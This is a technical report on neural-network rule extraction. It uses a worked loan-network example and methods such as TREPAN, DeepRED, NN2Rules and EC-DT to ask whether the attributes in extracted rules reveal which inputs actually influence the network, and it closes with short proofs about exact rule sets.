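# Extracted Rules as Evidence of Which Inputs Influence a Neural Network

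## What extracted rules are and what input influence means

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by fitting the function to past examples, and they stay fixed afterwards. The trained network maps each input to an output. For a lender, the input might be a list of facts about an applicant, such as income and age, and the output "approve" or "refuse". Each fact is called an attribute. Networks often predict well, but a person who reads thousands of weights learns little about how the attributes combine. Rule extraction is a family of methods that turn a trained network into readable if-then statements about its attributes.

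Readers usually take the attributes in the rules to be the ones the network relies on. Whether this inference is sound depends on where the rules came from and on what "relies on" means, which is less obvious than it seems.

### A loan network and its rules

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, works through a network small enough to check by hand. It has five yes-or-no attributes with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The network adds up the weights of the attributes that are true, subtracts 9, and gives a positive output if the result is above zero. Craven's attributes have no names. Let them be, in order, a steady income, owning a home, a long credit history, being married and having existing debts, and let a positive output mean "approve". Three rules then describe every approval:

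- If income is steady, the applicant owns a home and the credit history is long, approve.
- If income is steady, the applicant owns a home and there are no debts, approve.
- If income is steady, the credit history is long and there are no debts, approve.

The network refuses everyone else. The second rule is easy to verify. Income and a home contribute 10, which leaves 1 after subtracting 9. A long credit history could only add to that, and marriage adds nothing, so no attribute outside the rule can reverse the approval. Without the condition "no debts", though, the total can fall to −3 and the rule becomes false. A condition is redundant if the rule would still be true of the network without it. The second rule has no redundant conditions, but adding "is married" would give it one. The longer rule would still be true, even though marriage has a weight of zero.

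A rule is an if-then statement whose conditions test attributes and whose conclusion is a network output. A rule set is a collection of rules meant to describe the network. A decision tree (a flowchart of tests that ends in an output) also counts as a rule set, because each path through it is a rule. The three rules above, with refusal as the default, form an exact rule set because they agree with the network on all 32 possible inputs. Craven points out that any network with discrete attributes and output classes has an exact description of this kind, because it has finitely many possible inputs. But that description can be hard to find, since *n* yes-or-no attributes allow 3ⁿ possible rules of this form, or about 3.5 billion for twenty attributes. Many methods therefore use a surrogate instead, which is a simpler model built to imitate the network's outputs.

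### How well a rule set matches the network

Suppose a surrogate has a single rule: if income is steady and the credit history is long, approve; otherwise refuse. The rule's coverage is the share of inputs that meet its conditions, which is 8 of the 32, or 25%. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) calls this completeness. The rule's precision is the share of covered inputs for which the network's output matches the rule's conclusion. The network approves 6 of the 8, so precision is 75%.

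Fidelity describes the whole rule set. It is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the rule set and the network give the same output:

$$\text{fidelity}_D(R,f)=\Pr_{X\sim D}\left[R(X)=f(X)\right]$$

Here *f* is the network, *R* the rule set and *D* the distribution of inputs. The one-rule surrogate agrees with the network on 28 of the 32 inputs, so its fidelity is 87.5% if all inputs are equally likely.

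The same surrogate can have different fidelity on different applicants, so a fidelity figure is incomplete without the *D* in the formula. Among steady earners in the original pool, fidelity is only 75%. In a town where everyone with a long credit history owns a home and nobody else does, it would be 100%, because all four disagreements involved people who had one without the other. A surrogate that used "the applicant owns a home" instead of "the credit history is long" would also have 100% fidelity in that town, so fidelity there gives no reason to prefer one surrogate over the other.

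With real networks, too, how well a surrogate appears to match depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted simple logistic formulas in the neighbourhoods of 50 inputs near a small network's decision boundary. The mean squared gap between the formula's probability and the network's was 0.109 close to those inputs but 0.054 over the full neighbourhoods. Only 4.3% of the evaluation inputs fell in the inner region, so the poor match there had little effect on the overall score. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a house-price network and measured the match by R², where 1 is perfect. R² was about 0.65 for the middle 80% of the income range and 0.29 for the lowest tenth. Neither surrogate was a rule set, but averaging over inputs can hide a poor local match for any kind of surrogate.

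Exact rule sets avoid this problem but are longer. The method in *NN2Rules* (2022) produces a rule list with 100% fidelity by construction, and also a shorter list that is easier to read but matches the network less often.

### The 1995 criteria

Work on rule extraction goes back to the late 1980s, when Gallant wrote a routine to explain the conclusions of a simple network (Zhou, 2004, *Rule Extraction*). By the mid-1990s there were enough methods that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) classified them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They thought networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Their survey gave the field its standard vocabulary and four criteria for judging rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the rules classify correctly. Rules are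 consistent if the sets extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples alike. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

Zhou objected that two of these criteria, fidelity and accuracy, conflict. Where the network makes a mistake, a rule set cannot match both the network and the truth. Zhou proposed dropping fidelity when the goal is a good readable classifier, and dropping accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. For the second goal, rules that outperform the network are a problem because they describe something other than the network.

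That seems right, but none of the four criteria tests whether the attributes in the rules are the ones that influence the network's output. Consistency comes closest, though it compares only the rules' classifications, not their conditions. In the imaginary town, the surrogate that uses home ownership and the one that uses credit history are perfectly consistent with each other.

### Four senses of influence

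"This attribute drives the output" can mean at least four things. Below, $x_i$ is the value of attribute *i*, and $x_{-i}$ denotes the values of all the other attributes.

The weakest is dependence. The network depends on an attribute if changing that attribute alone changes the output for at least one input:

$$\text{there exist } x \text{ and } x'_i \text{ with } f(x_i,x_{-i})\neq f(x'_i,x_{-i})$$

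Dependence is a yes-or-no matter and takes no account of how common the input is. Interventional influence does. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, define it as the chance that the output changes when someone replaces the attribute with a random value, drawn from its overall distribution without regard to the rest of the input:

$$\Pr\left[f(X_i,X_{-i})\neq f(U_i,X_{-i})\right],\qquad U_i \text{ independent of } X$$

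Their motivating example is a moving company that screens job applicants. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated with each other and with hiring. When an analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random one, the number of women approved stays the same. When the analyst does the same with lifting ability, women's hiring rises by 20%. These tests show that the classifier relies on lifting ability, which the correlation between gender and hiring could not have shown.

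Conditional influence uses the same comparison but draws the new value from those that usually accompany the other attributes:

$$\Pr\left[f(X_i,X_{-i})\neq f(V_i,X_{-i})\right],\qquad V_i\sim P(X_i\mid X_{-i})$$

The loan network shows how much these can differ. Suppose each attribute is present in half of all applicants. In the first pool, the attributes are unrelated. In the town, home ownership and credit history always coincide, and the other attributes are unrelated.

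| Attribute | In the exact rules | Dependence | Interventional influence, first pool | Interventional influence, town | Conditional influence, town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | yes | yes | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Home | yes | yes | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Credit history | yes | yes | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Debts | yes | yes | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Married | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network depends on debts, and they appear in two of the three exact rules. But they never decide an application in the town, because every applicant there has either both a home and a credit history or neither. Home ownership has interventional influence in the town but no conditional influence, because given the credit history, only one value of home ownership can be drawn.

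The fourth sense of influence concerns a single decision. Datta and colleagues measure it as the chance that randomly replacing an input's value changes the output for a particular person. Interventional influence is the average of this chance over everyone. For an applicant with a steady income, a home, a long credit history and no debts, only income can change the approval by itself. Without the home, the third rule still applies, and without the long credit history, the second does. Without both, the applicant is no longer approved. Datta and colleagues also measure the joint influence of sets of attributes, because testing one attribute at a time would miss cases like this.

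Measuring interventional influence by changing inputs independently can produce combinations that would never occur. Burger changed the mean radius and mean perimeter of cell nuclei in a breast-cancer dataset, two measurements that are almost perfectly correlated. When the changes were independent, 66% of the resulting pairs were unusual by the standard of the real data, compared with 12% when the changes preserved the correlation. A network's outputs on unusual inputs still describe its behavior, but that behavior may not matter in practice.

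All four senses concern the network's output, not real-world outcomes. An attribute may be strongly associated with actual repayment yet have no effect on the network. An attribute can also affect the network without being associated with repayment, if the network has learned a chance pattern in its training data. Eshbaugh gives a case where the gap between network and world can be measured. A linear surrogate matched an insurance-cost network with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67, worse than the 0.78 of a linear model fitted directly to the data. Influence on the network is even further from causation in the world. Changing the income entry in an application may flip the network's output, but it gives no evidence on whether higher earnings would make the applicant more likely to repay.

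### Attribution scores

The main alternative to rules is the attribution score, a number expressing how much an attribute matters. Permutation importance scrambles one attribute across the dataset and measures how much worse the predictions become. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) formalises this as model reliance, the ratio of the error after scrambling to the error before, so that 1 means no reliance. Because the ratio depends on the true outcomes, an attribute could change many outputs and still score 1 if the error stayed the same. SHAP, another common method, is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It adds attributes to the known information one at a time, in every possible order, and each attribute's score is its average effect on the expected output. The expectation can be interventional or conditional, and this choice can change the scores. *Manifold Restricted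 Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a network whose output is $x_1$, with a second attribute $x_2$ that is only correlated with $x_1$. The interventional Shapley value of $x_2$ is zero. If the two attributes match nine times in ten and both equal 1, the conditional version assigns 0.3 to $x_1$ and 0.2 to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the network. Conditional influence, as defined above, is always zero for such an attribute, because redrawing it doesn't change the output.

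Researchers disagree about whether to prefer the interventional or the conditional version. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional one for almost every use, because the conditional one conflates association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for risk management and object to scores that depend on inputs the data never contain. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes the choice depend on the purpose, and *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses separate indices for influence with and without the contribution of correlated inputs. The interventional version is the natural default for finding out what a given network relies on, but the conditional one is still useful for checking whether that reliance shows up among realistic inputs.

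### From rules to influence

This report examines the inference that an attribute influences a network because it appears in the extracted rules. People often also infer, without noticing, that an attribute has no influence if it is absent from the rules. An auditor does this when they look for gender in a rule set, don't find it, and stop investigating.

*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) says that rule extraction can "explain which aspects of the input data had an effect" on a specific output. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) holds that conclusions drawn from an extracted tree become more reliable as the tree's fidelity rises. Doubts arise mainly when inputs are correlated. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, warns that correlated inputs may bias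 the surrogate model and, in turn, the analysis of it.

Both inferences fail if we change the town once more, so that its steady earners are exactly its married applicants. The rule "if the applicant is married and owns a home, approve" then has a fidelity of 100%, because it matches the network on every applicant in town. The rule includes marriage even though the network gives it a weight of zero. Marriage is a proxy, an attribute that predicts the output only because it is correlated with one the network uses. The rule also omits income, credit history and debts, all of which the network depends on. The three exact rules for the same network contain exactly the attributes it depends on.

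## How rules are extracted from a network

The 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues sorted extraction methods by how much of the network they use. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its recorded inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods also use the network's internal parts, and eclectic methods mix the two approaches. The category matters less for judging influence than the step where a procedure includes an attribute in a rule or drops it. That step sometimes depends on the network's weights and sometimes only on which inputs were sampled.

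### Treating the network as a black box

TREPAN, a black-box method from the mid-1990s, still serves as a baseline for newer ones. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built it by adapting the usual way of learning a decision tree from examples. A tree learner tries every available test on the examples, keeps the one that best separates the outputs, and then repeats this within each branch. The procedure is greedy, because it picks the best test at each point without looking ahead. A common measure of "best" is information gain:

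$$\text{gain}(A)=H(Y)-\sum_a P(A=a)\,H(Y\mid A=a)$$

Here *Y* is the network's output, *A* is the attribute under test, and *H* is entropy, which is 0 bits when all outputs agree and 1 bit when two outputs are equally common. If the attributes in the previous section's loan network are unrelated and each is present in half of all applicants, steady income has a gain of 0.31 bits. Home ownership, credit history and debts have gains of 0.06 bits each, and marriage has none, so income becomes the first test. TREPAN uses a variant called the gain ratio, which divides the gain by the entropy of the split. The two are equal for even splits like these.

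An ordinary tree learner divides its training examples among the branches, so it may choose the lower tests using only a handful of examples. TREPAN makes more examples by drawing a random value for each attribute, subject to the tests on the path to the current node, and running the network on the result. Craven and Shavlik call this a query. In their experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 inputs, counting both training examples and queries, before choosing each test. The random values follow each attribute's own distribution in the training data, but TREPAN draws each attribute separately, so the queries don't preserve correlations between attributes.

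TREPAN's tests can also combine attributes. An *m*-of-*n* test holds when at least *m* of its *n* conditions hold. Among steady earners, the loan network approves exactly those who meet at least two of the conditions "owns a home", "long credit history" and "no debts", so one 2-of-3 test can replace three rules. To find such a test, TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one, as long as the gain ratio improves. Starting from "owns a home", it could move to "at least one of home and credit history" and then to the 2-of-3 test.

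An attribute stays out if the tree stops growing before it wins a place. A node gets no further tests once TREPAN is confident that nearly all inputs reaching it have the same output:

$$\Pr(p_c<1-\varepsilon)<\delta$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of inputs at the node that get the most common output, and Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. TREPAN may therefore never test an attribute at a node where it changes the output for only 3% of the inputs. They also capped the tree at 15 tests. TREPAN expands nodes in order of the share of inputs that reach them, multiplied by the share of those inputs that the tree still gets wrong. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 10% of them wrong, scores 0.04 and is expanded before a node that 5% reach, with half of them wrong, which scores 0.025. Attributes that matter only in rare cases are therefore the most likely to be left out when the tree reaches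 the cap.

Extracted trees can match the network well while omitting many of its input attributes. On a task of recognising protein-coding regions in DNA, with 64 attributes, the trees had a fidelity of 92.4% and contained 36 conditions on average. A typical tree therefore omitted at least 28 attributes, but the procedure does not show that the network ignores them.

#### Correlated attributes and joint effects

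Greedy splitting has trouble with correlated attributes. In the last version of the imaginary town, home ownership always comes with a long credit history, and the steady earners are exactly the married applicants. Suppose a tree learner uses only the town's applicants, labelled with the network's outputs, and makes no queries. Income, marriage, home ownership and credit history each have a gain of 0.31 bits, so the first split depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the columns. Once the tree splits on marriage, income has no gain left, because it divides the applicants in the same way. The finished tree contains only one attribute from each pair.

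TREPAN's queries break the tie between income and marriage. Some queries combine a steady income with being unmarried, and the network approves some of those, so marriage no longer seems useful for predicting its decisions. But TREPAN doesn't always make queries. Training examples count towards the 1,000-input minimum, so a node that enough of them reach can meet it without any queries. In large datasets this would happen near the top of the tree, where the most prominent attributes are. Some versions of TREPAN never make queries. *NN2Rules*, for example, used a simplified version fitted only to the training inputs as its baseline. A drawback of queries is that part of the tree may describe how the network treats applicants who don't exist.

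Greedy splitting can also miss attributes that matter only jointly, even when the attributes are uncorrelated. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two attributes is true. If each is true half the time, independently of the other, knowing one attribute does not reduce uncertainty about the output. Each therefore has a gain of zero, although together they determine the output. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, encountered this problem with a network that had learned the XOR of two of its ten attributes. A greedy tree fitted to the network's outputs contained no tests, so it always gave the same answer.

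TREPAN's *m*-of-*n* search would help here only if the starting condition happened to involve one of the two relevant attributes. Adding the other would then raise the gain from zero to 0.31 bits. From any other starting condition, no single addition helps.

### Working layer by layer

Most networks compute their output through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function. The first layer takes the attributes as inputs, and each later layer takes the results of the layer before it, called activations. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is a deep network.

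Most early decompositional methods, NeuroRule among them, handled only one hidden layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, extended one such method, CRED, to deep networks. DeepRED works backwards from the output:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record all the activations.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. A path through it might read "if unit A is above 0.6 and unit B is at most 0.1, approve".
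3. Treat each of those conditions as a yes-or-no target and fit a tree that predicts it from the layer before.
4. Repeat until the conditions refer to input attributes, then substitute the rules into one another to get rules from attributes to output.

The last step can produce a very large number of rules. A rule with three conditions, each with four possible replacements, becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and this happens again at every layer. DeepRED can simplify the network beforehand. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues note, this includes pruning inputs that seem unimportant, and a pruned input can't appear in any rule.

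Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the multiplication. It fits one tree for each hidden layer, predicting the network's output directly from that layer's activations. For each resulting rule, it marks which training inputs satisfy all the conditions together, then fits a tree that predicts this from the attributes. The final rules decide by majority vote. Because ECLAIRE replaces each rule's conditions together, the number of rules grows far more slowly. On a breast-cancer task, it produced an average of 48 rules across five data splits, with a standard deviation of 15. REM-D, an optimised version of DeepRED, produced 1,573 with a standard deviation of 2,936. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the wide spread to the trees, which can change a lot when the training examples change a little, and to the substitution step, which multiplies those changes.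 If so, an attribute that appears in the rules from one split may well be missing from the rules from the next.

DeepRED and ECLAIRE both examine the network's hidden units, but they can still pick up proxies because they choose the attributes in a rule by fitting a greedy tree to the training inputs. Suppose a hidden unit in a loan network responds to income and has a weight of zero on marriage. In the town, the unit's activation is high for exactly the married applicants, so a tree can explain the activation by marriage. The zero weight would show that marriage does not influence the unit, but both methods use the weights only to compute activations.

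A tree learner can also discard attributes before it builds the tree. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the tree learner C5.0 with an option called winnowing, which removes attributes that look unhelpful. Winnowing could remove an attribute whose effect depends on another attribute.

#### From output to inputs in a small XOR network

In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) traced their layer-by-layer method on a network small enough to follow in full. The network has two yes-or-no inputs, hidden layers of four and two units, and one output. They trained it on the four XOR cases, each repeated twice. Their method fits trees backwards from the output, as DeepRED does, but keeps each layer's rules separate instead of substituting them into one another. The result is an answer set program, a collection of logical rules from which a solver can derive the output.

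The extracted rules use only one unit from each hidden layer. Their activations are as follows.

| Inputs | First-layer unit | Second-layer unit | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.223 | −0.441 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.746 | −0.231 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.702 | 0.521 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.923 | −0.372 | 0 |

The first tree predicts the output from the second hidden layer using a single threshold. If the second-layer unit is at or below −0.372, the output is 0; otherwise it is 1.

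The next tree uses the first hidden layer to predict when that condition holds. The condition holds if the first-layer unit is at or below 0.223, or above 0.746.

Two more trees turn these conditions into tests on the inputs. The first-layer unit's value is at or below 0.223 only when both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 only when both are 1. Together, the rules give an output of 0 when the inputs are equal and 1 when they differ.

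Both attributes enter at the last step. A greedy tree could not find XOR directly, but it can find "both inputs are 0" because each input has a gain of 0.31 bits for that target. The hidden layer has divided a joint effect into parts that a greedy tree can find, which is the main advantage of working layer by layer.

However, the choice of hidden unit was partly arbitrary. In the published activations, any of the four first-layer units could have separated the cases with two thresholds. Trieu and Son measure a hidden unit's impact by how often it occurs in the extracted rules, so their score partly reflects how the tree learner breaks ties. They also score attributes by frequency, and in a test with ten attributes, the two relevant ones scored highest.

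As published, the method's first tree predicts the training labels rather than the network's own outputs. The two are the same if the network gets every training example right, but otherwise some rules may describe the labels and not the network.

### Extracting rules with a guarantee

Validity-interval analysis, unlike the methods described so far, guarantees that its rules are true of the network. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* uses it to prove rules by contradiction. The analysis gives each unit an interval of allowed activations. The intervals for the inputs come from the rule's conditions, and the interval for the output contains only values that would make the rule false. The analysis then works forwards and backwards through the layers, using linear programming (a technique for optimising under linear constraints) to narrow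 each interval to values compatible with the others. If an interval becomes empty, no input can both meet the conditions and produce an output that contradicts the rule, so the rule is true.

The procedure can find a rule by starting from a single input and widening the interval for each attribute a little at a time, checking that the proof still holds after each change. An attribute drops out of the rule when its interval covers its whole range.

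The loan network shows how this works. Start with a married applicant who has a steady income, a home, a long credit history and no debts. Now let home ownership and marriage take any value from 0 to 1. The weighted sum minus 9 then lies between

$$6+4+0-9=1\quad\text{and}\quad 6+4+4-9=5.$$

A refusal requires a value of zero or less, which is impossible here, so both attributes drop out. The remaining rule contains income, credit history and no debts. If the search had freed the debts attribute first, it would have kept home ownership and produced a different rule for the same applicant. Marriage drops out in any order, but the order determines whether home ownership stays, even though the network depends on it.

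Thrun tested the method on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm, looking for joint angles at which the arm is safe from hitting the table. One starting position had ten bounds, two for each of five joints. The procedure removed eight of them, leaving a rule with an upper limit of 90.5° on the second joint and 27.3° on the third. This rule covered 17.1% of all arm positions. About 11 rules were enough to cover half of the positions, but 10,000 covered only 84.4%, because rules near the boundary between safe and unsafe become very narrow. Attributes that matter only in the uncovered region may not appear in the rules.

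Thrun's analysis treats each layer of weights separately, so it sometimes fails to prove a true rule. A condition may then stay in the rule only because the analysis couldn't prove it redundant, so a condition's presence is weaker evidence than its removal, which is backed by a proof.

#### NN2Rules and the order of attributes

Validity-interval analysis proves one rule at a time, and its rules may never cover every input. NN2Rules produces the exact rule list mentioned earlier. It applies to networks whose input attributes have a fixed set of possible values, so numerical attributes such as age must first be divided into ranges. The hidden units can use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

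For each unit in the first layer, the method finds combinations of attribute values that determine whether the unit's weighted sum is positive, whatever values the remaining attributes take. Under each combination, the unit's output is either zero or a known weighted sum of the inputs. The method then combines these cases layer by layer until it has determined the network's output. It uses only the network's weights and no training data.

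But the method considers attributes in a fixed order, to keep the search manageable. A rule can't test the fifth attribute without first giving a value to each of the other four. Applied to the loan network in its original order of income, home, credit history, marriage and debts, this constraint gives five rules for approval:

- steady income, home, long credit history
- steady income, home, no long credit history, married, no debts
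- steady income, home, no long credit history, unmarried, no debts
- steady income, no home, long credit history, married, no debts
- steady income, no home, long credit history, unmarried, no debts

Marriage appears in four of the five rules, although its weight is zero. If it came first in the order, it would appear in all of them. *NN2Rules* acknowledges that the fixed order splits rules into longer, narrower ones. So even an exact rule set can repeatedly include an attribute that has no effect.

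On census data with nine attributes, the full list had 12,802 rules for the positive output. Dropping every rule that no training example satisfied left 553. The shorter list again depends on the training data, and attributes that matter only for unusual combinations of values can disappear from it. On a nursery-admissions dataset, a list shortened in the same way had a fidelity of 98.5% on the test inputs overall but only 53.1% on those the network got wrong.

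#### EC-DT and conditions with many attributes

Binning is unnecessary if the rules can contain weighted sums. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, use this to convert any ReLU network into an equivalent decision tree, which they call EC-DT. Each test in the tree asks whether one hidden unit is active, meaning that its weighted sum is positive. For unit *j* in the first layer, the test is

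$$\sum_i w_{ij}x_i+\beta_j>0,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight on attribute *i* and $\beta_j$ is the bias. Once the tree has settled which first-layer units are active, each second-layer unit is also a weighted sum of the original attributes, so its test has the same form. The process continues to the output. The algorithm deletes paths whose conditions contradict each other. The number of possible paths doubles with each hidden unit, so two layers of five units already allow 1,024 before any deletions.

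In exchange for perfect fidelity, the conditions become hard to interpret. One dataset asks whether a patch of an image is human skin, given its blue, green and red values from 0 to 255. A rule from an ordinary C5 tree requires blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231. An EC-DT rule for the same task has eleven conditions, and all three colours appear in every one. The first is

$$-0.47B+1.51G+0.04R>-5.23.$$

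Varying red over its full range changes this sum by about 10, while varying green changes it by about 385. Both inputs are in the condition, but green has far more influence on whether it holds.

Training rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so when every attribute feeds every first-layer unit, nearly every attribute appears in nearly every condition. An attribute's presence in a condition is therefore almost no evidence that it influences the output. Even a large weight doesn't show that the output depends on an attribute. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, their effects on the output cancel. The attributes that feed them still appear in the tree's conditions, but changing those attributes doesn't change the output through these units.

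### Networks that are already formulas

It is also possible to train a network so that there is nothing left to extract. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement's truth is a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). "Not *x*" has the value 1 − *x*. The logic's versions of "and" and "or" are

$$x\otimes y=\max(0,x+y-1),\qquad x\oplus y=\min(1,x+y).$$

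These are also calculations that a simple unit can perform. For a unit to be readable as a formula, it must meet these conditions:

- Its inputs lie between 0 and 1.
- It cuts off its result at 0 and 1 but otherwise leaves the weighted sum unchanged.
- Every weight is −1, 0 or +1.
- Its bias is either 1 − *p* or *n*, where *p* is the number of weights equal to +1 and *n* the number equal to −1.

The unit computes "and" when its bias is 1 − *p*, and "or" when its bias is *n*. A weight of −1 negates the input, and a weight of 0 removes it. For example, two inputs with weights of +1 and a bias of −1 give max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), which is "*x* and *y*". If every unit meets the conditions, combining their formulas gives one formula that equals the network, so an attribute missing from that formula has no influence.

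Ordinary networks don't meet these conditions, so training has to push their weights to whole numbers. Leandro tried three ways of doing this on six datasets. A second-order training method combined with shortcut connections between layers succeeded in all ten runs on a small benchmark called MONK-3 but in none on a breast-cancer dataset. The other two always produced whole-number weights. But whole-number weights are not enough, because the biases may not fit. The method must then replace some units with the closest available formula, which only approximates the network.

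On MONK-3, one run produced an exact formula that used two of the 17 inputs, body shape and jacket colour, and was 97.2% accurate. On heart-disease data, another run produced a formula that used five of 22 inputs and was 85.0% accurate on held-out patients.

The heart-disease results also suggest that weights can be misleading evidence of an input's influence. Leandro reports that the number of narrowed vessels was the only input selected in all ten runs of one training method. Yet that method's benchmark accuracy was 60.0% with no variation across ten runs, which Leandro attributes to networks that always give the same answer. If these are the same runs, the vessel count was selected in networks whose output did not depend on any input. A formula can have the same problem, since "*x* and not *x*" contains *x* but is always 0 in this logic.

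For each method, the table shows how the rules can include an attribute the network ignores or omit one it uses.

| Method | What it uses | Guarantee | How an ignored attribute can enter | How a used attribute can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Training inputs, queries and network outputs | None | It is correlated with a used attribute and the node has few or no queries | It has no gain alone, affects too few inputs, or misses the size limit |
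| DeepRED | Training inputs, activations and outputs | None | A tree uses it to predict a hidden unit's activation | Pruning removes it, or a correlated attribute takes its place |
| ECLAIRE | Training inputs, activations and outputs | None | A tree uses it to predict a package of hidden conditions | Winnowing removes it, or a correlated attribute takes its place |
| xDNN(ASP) | Training inputs, labels and activations | None in general | A tree uses it to predict a hidden unit's activation | A correlated attribute takes its place |
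| Validity-interval analysis | Weights and starting inputs | Each rule is true of the network | The proof is too cautious to remove it | It matters only where no rule applies, or other conditions make it redundant |
| NN2Rules | Weights; training inputs for the shorter list | The full list is exact | The fixed order requires it | Only in the shorter list, if no training example satisfies its rules |
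| EC-DT | Weights | Exact for ReLU networks | It has a nonzero weight, but its effects cancel | It can't, if the tree is exact |
| Łukasiewicz networks | Weights, after special training | Exact if every unit meets the conditions | Its effects cancel within the formula | Only if the formula is approximate |

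## What can be proved about the attributes in a rule

A network with two inputs is enough to show how an ignored attribute can end up in a rule. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be yes-or-no attributes that each equal 1 half the time and agree in 95% of cases. The network outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. A method that sees only a sample of its outputs might produce this rule set:

- If $x_2=1$, output 1; otherwise output 0.

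It matches the network whenever the two attributes agree, so its fidelity is 0.95. Yet $x_2$ has no influence in any of the four senses defined earlier, because changing it never changes the output. Even perfect fidelity would not solve the problem. The next rule set agrees with the network on all four possible inputs:

- If $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$, output 1.
- If $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, output 1.
- Otherwise, output 0.

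Two of its rules still contain $x_2$. The first rule set misleads because it is false for some inputs, and the second because it has conditions it doesn't need. A few short proofs show what a reader can infer when a rule set lacks one or both of these faults. The proofs assume that attributes are discrete and that each condition tests a single attribute, which excludes the weighted sums in EC-DT.

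### Attributes missing from an exact rule set

An exact rule set must contain every attribute the network depends on. If an exact rule set never tests attribute *i*, the same conditions hold for any two inputs that differ only in *i*, so the rule set gives both inputs the same output. Because the rule set is exact, the network also gives them the same output, and therefore doesn't depend on *i*. The argument also applies to ordered lists, majority votes and default outputs.

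If an exact rule set does not mention an attribute such as gender, an auditor can therefore conclude that changing that attribute alone will never change a decision. The network may still use a proxy for gender, but the proxy will then appear in the rules.

"Exact" here has to mean agreement on every possible input, including inputs that never occur in the data. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that perfect fidelity on the data is not enough. In their example, $x_1$ is a random number from a bell curve and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The model outputs 1 if $x_2\geq 0$, while the explanation outputs 1 if $x_1\geq 0$. The two always agree on the data, so fidelity is perfect, but they share no attributes. If $x_2$ is an attribute that users consider unacceptable, such as race, and $x_1$ is one they want to see, the explanation makes an unacceptable model look acceptable.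 An input with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$ would expose the difference, but it has probability zero.

### Attributes present in a true rule

If a rule is true of the network everywhere and has no redundant conditions, the network depends on every attribute in it. The proof starts by deleting the condition on some attribute *j*. The condition wasn't redundant, so the shorter rule is false, and some input meets all the remaining conditions but gets an output other than the rule's conclusion. That input must violate the deleted condition, because otherwise the full rule would apply to it. Changing only attribute *j* so that the condition holds makes the full rule apply, which switches the output to the rule's conclusion, so the network depends on *j*.

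Technically, at least one input must satisfy the full rule. The rule "if $x_2=1$ and $x_2=0$, output 1" is true of the two-attribute network only because no input satisfies it. Deleting either condition makes the rule false, even though the network ignores $x_2$.

Logicians call the conditions of such a rule a prime implicant, meaning that together they guarantee the output and no smaller subset of them does. In the exact rule set above, deleting $x_2=1$ from the first rule leaves "if $x_1=1$, output 1", which is still true, so the condition on $x_2$ is redundant and the first rule's conditions are not a prime implicant. The condition in "if $x_2=1$, output 1" is not a prime implicant either, because the rule is false when $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$.

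The proof applies to one condition at a time, so a reader interested in a single attribute doesn't have to prune the whole rule. If a true rule becomes false when its condition on age is deleted, the network depends on age, even if other conditions are redundant. Checking this against a network can take a lot of computation, because the check has to cover every possible input.

Together, the two results explain why the three loan rules contained exactly the attributes that the loan network depends on. An exact rule set must include every such attribute, and a prime implicant can't contain any others. The list from NN2Rules is exact, but its rules aren't all prime implicants, so marriage could appear in it.

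Neither result shows how large the influence is. Dependence requires only one input where the attribute matters, and that input may be rare or never occur, as with debts in the imaginary town.

### Redundant conditions in decision trees

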